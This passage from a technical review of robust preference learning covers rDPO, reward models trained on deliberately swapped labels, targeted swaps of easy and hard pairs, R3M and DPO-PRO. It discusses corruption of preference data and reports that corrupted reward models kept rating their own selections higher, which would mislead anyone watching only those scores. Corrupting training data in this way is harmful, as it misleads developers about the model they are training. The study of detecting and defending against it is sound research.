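The scores for the direct methods are from step 1,000. Ordinary DPO did worse earlier in training, with a mean of 0.72 at step 400, while rDPO stayed at 0.99 throughout. The standard deviation of DPO's final scores was 0.32, close to the largest possible for a mean of 0.88, so nearly every review must have scored close to 0 or 1, and about one in eight was clearly negative. These standard deviations measure the spread between reviews, not how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

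As the theory predicts, the correction recovers what is lost to random flips. But the set-up also favours rDPO. In the clean data the higher-scoring review is always preferred, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a score difference of 1 would give it only a 73.1% chance of being preferred. After the flips it is preferred 60% of the time, however large the difference. With ε set to 40%, the correction turns 60% back into 100%, so the rDPO loss has no minimum at any finite reward difference, and training keeps pushing the implicit rewards of the two reviews apart. Ordinary DPO stops at an implicit reward difference of about 0.41 for a typical pair. The stronger push helps rDPO on mean sentiment, which does not penalise moving away from the reference policy. Ordinary DPO with a smaller β would also have moved further from that policy, and might have closed part of the gap.

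The table does not establish whether the reward route or the direct route is more robust. PPO lost more than DPO, but the two procedures differ in many ways besides how they treat labels. For instance, PPO made one pass over the training set after the reward model's 1,000 steps. The conservative loss also helped PPO but harmed DPO, which the analysis of the loss alone would not predict.

A second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues with no added noise. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for rDPO and found that 10% gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then measured how much preference training with each method raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. A language model judged the comparisons.

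| Policy model | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7b | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

This suggests that rDPO can be useful on ordinary data, but nobody knows the true flip rate in that data or whether the errors are random. The comparison also gives rDPO an advantage over conservative DPO, which used the value of ε that worked best for rDPO.

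### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how increasing levels of corruption affect a reward model. Wu used the same dialogue dataset, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels. At each level, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times, both with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

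Accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% at 30% corruption. The reward margin, the average difference in fitted reward between the preferred and rejected responses, fell much faster. It halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma.

Random flips should have this effect, because they shrink reward differences without changing the ranking. The theory also roughly predicts the halving point. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit loses half of a reward difference of 4 when 10% of labels flip, half of a difference of 2 at 20%, and half of a very small difference at 25%. DeBERTa's 16.3% lies within this range. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than predicted, since every difference should have at least halved by 25%. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. Another possible explanation is that Gemma,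 which saw the data only once, had not reached its full margins even on the original labels.

If every reward difference halves, halving the KL weight β restores the same policy, so a smaller margin does not by itself mean worse decisions. Wu therefore also tested selection, which depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, a corrupted reward model picked the best of the first N, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the choice. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model still gave its own choices higher scores as N grew, so someone watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement even at 50% corruption.

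Flipped labels shrink the margins, but selection gets worse because they also make the data less informative. By the factor (1−2ε)² from the analysis of rDPO, 160,800 comparisons with 30% of labels flipped carry about as much information as 26,000 clean ones. At 50% they carry none, and the network relies on superficial patterns instead. Wu found that scores then correlated with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

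The original labels are also noisy. Wu's human participants agreed with them only 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. The swaps therefore add to an unknown amount of existing disagreement, and the reward model used as the standard in the selection test was also trained on these noisy labels.

Several of the algorithms covered by the theorems need an upper limit on ε, and these results show that test accuracy is a poor guide to it. Wu could detect even 10% corruption statistically, but only by training several models or comparing with a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

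### Swaps aimed at easy or hard pairs

Wu also swapped labels according to how clear the preference was. One condition swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins (the easy pairs), and another swapped those of the 30% with the smallest (the hard pairs). This is closer to strong label corruption than random flipping is, although Wu did not design the rule to do as much harm as possible.

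| Swapped labels | Test pairs that DeBERTa ranks differently from the baseline |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, easy pairs | 23% |
| 30%, hard pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

At the same corrupted fraction ε, swapping hard pairs changed about twice as many rankings as random swaps. This supports the theory's general point that the damage does not depend on ε alone. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns most from close calls.

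A linear reward model would behave in the opposite way. Suppose 30% of comparisons have a feature difference of 2, 40% have a difference of 1, and 30% have a difference of 0.25, and the true parameter is 1. Reversing all labels in the first group lowers the estimate to −0.33, so the learner ranks every pair wrongly, while reversing all labels in the last group lowers it only to 0.96. In logistic regression, a reversed label pulls the estimate down in proportion to the pair's true reward difference, so reversing the clearest pairs does the most damage. A neural network need not follow this rule, because it can learn different things about different kinds of pairs. But the mismatch is large enough that the experiment is worth repeating before anyone designs a defence around hard pairs.

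The study also gives two examples of how wrong labels could enter a dataset unnoticed. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of these swaps. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release. No theorem in this field gives a useful guarantee at that level of corruption unless the learner knows how the errors arose.

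### Tampering before and after privacy noise

Zhou and colleagues proved for linear models that tampering does more harm after privacy noise is added than before. They report that experiments on GPT2-large show the same difference beyond the linear case.

Such an experiment needs a form of corruption other than random flipping. If privacy noise flips each label with probability η and corruption flips it with probability ε, the total flip probability is η + ε − 2ηε in either order, so the two orders produce statistically identical datasets. The order matters when an adversary pushes labels in a particular direction, as in the earlier one-feature example.

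The GPT2-large result supports the ranking of the two cases but does not test the size of the bounds. The bounds also depend on the link constant κ and on coverage, which are both hard to measure when training changes every layer of the network.

### Methods that do not need the flip rate

Random flipping with a known ε is a convenient assumption, but developers rarely know the rate. R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), instead treats wrong labels as outliers. It gives every comparison its own adjustment δ to the reward difference and charges for using it. If z is the fitted reward difference in favour of the recorded winner, the loss is

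−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|.

The best δ is zero for most records. When the recorded label has a probability below 1−λ, the learner raises δ until the probability reaches 1−λ. The record's weight in the gradient therefore never exceeds λ, even if the label is very unlikely under the model.

In the one-feature example, λ = 0.5 raised the estimate under strong downward label corruption from 0.54 to 0.88, but on clean data it raised a correct estimate of 1.00 to 1.49. Trimmed maximum likelihood gave almost the same estimates, 0.85 and 1.46, because it also discounts surprising but uncorrupted labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that the theory for R3M bounds the error of the reward estimate but not the performance of the final policy.

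Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, take a different approach with DPO-PRO. Their method starts from a score q, which estimates how likely people are to prefer the first response. Several annotators' votes or a reward model can supply it. The learner then assumes that the true probability p is the least favourable one satisfying

(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q(1 − q),

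where ρ sets the amount of caution. The solution has a simple formula, so DPO-PRO costs hardly more than DPO. Earlier methods, such as Dr. DPO, guard against changes in the distribution of the whole dataset, prompts and responses included. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes them too cautious.

They tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preference probabilities q* through the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, the learner saw

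q_α = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*)

and did not know α. They compared the method with DPO and Dr. DPO at three noise levels, and also applied it to a public health task in which a language model designs reward functions for allocating resources. They report that DPO-PRO was consistently more robust to noisy preferences than existing variants of DPO.

This noise is milder than random flipping at the same rate because the learner sees each pair's exact shifted probability rather than a single vote drawn from it. To show where DPO-PRO's robustness comes from, the table gives the probabilities that best fit each pair on its own, for α = 30% and ρ = 0.1.

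| True preference | Noisy score, which DPO fits | Probability that DPO-PRO fits |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 53% |
| 80% | 62% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 50% |

DPO-PRO moves even further from the true preferences than DPO does, so it does not undo the noise. It also ignores every pair with a noisy score between about 35% and 65%. Any benefit therefore comes from staying closer to the reference policy when the evidence is weak. rDPO instead strengthens the recorded preferences and relies on a correct value of ε.

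When each comparison has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the permitted range shrinks to a single value, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. The theorems in this field concern labels of this kind. For developers who want protection in this case, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

### How close do the tests come to the theorems?

Each experiment meets some of the theory's assumptions but not others. The preferences in the DPO-PRO test follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction, but the test uses scores instead of labels. The film reviews in the rDPO test come from the reference model, as the theory requires, but the labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Wu's random swaps fit the assumption of random flipping, but they were applied to labels that were already noisy. All three experiments train neural networks, so the bounds for linear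 rewards and log-linear policies do not apply.

The methods that have been run on language models are simple. rDPO and DPO-PRO each change a few lines of the DPO loss. None of the experiments described here uses a language model to test the trimmed fit with whitening and filtering, pessimistic planning over a likelihood-based confidence set, or the primal-dual planner.

A test at the scale of Wu's experiment would be far from meeting the conditions of the strongest theorem. Suppose a developer froze DeBERTa and trained a linear reward model on the 768 features of its last layer. Even with ideally balanced data, Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage would allow at most about 0.1% corruption, or 167 of the 160,800 comparisons, whereas Wu's lowest non-zero level was 10%. At 0.1% corruption, the theorem would also require on the order of 700 million comparisons.
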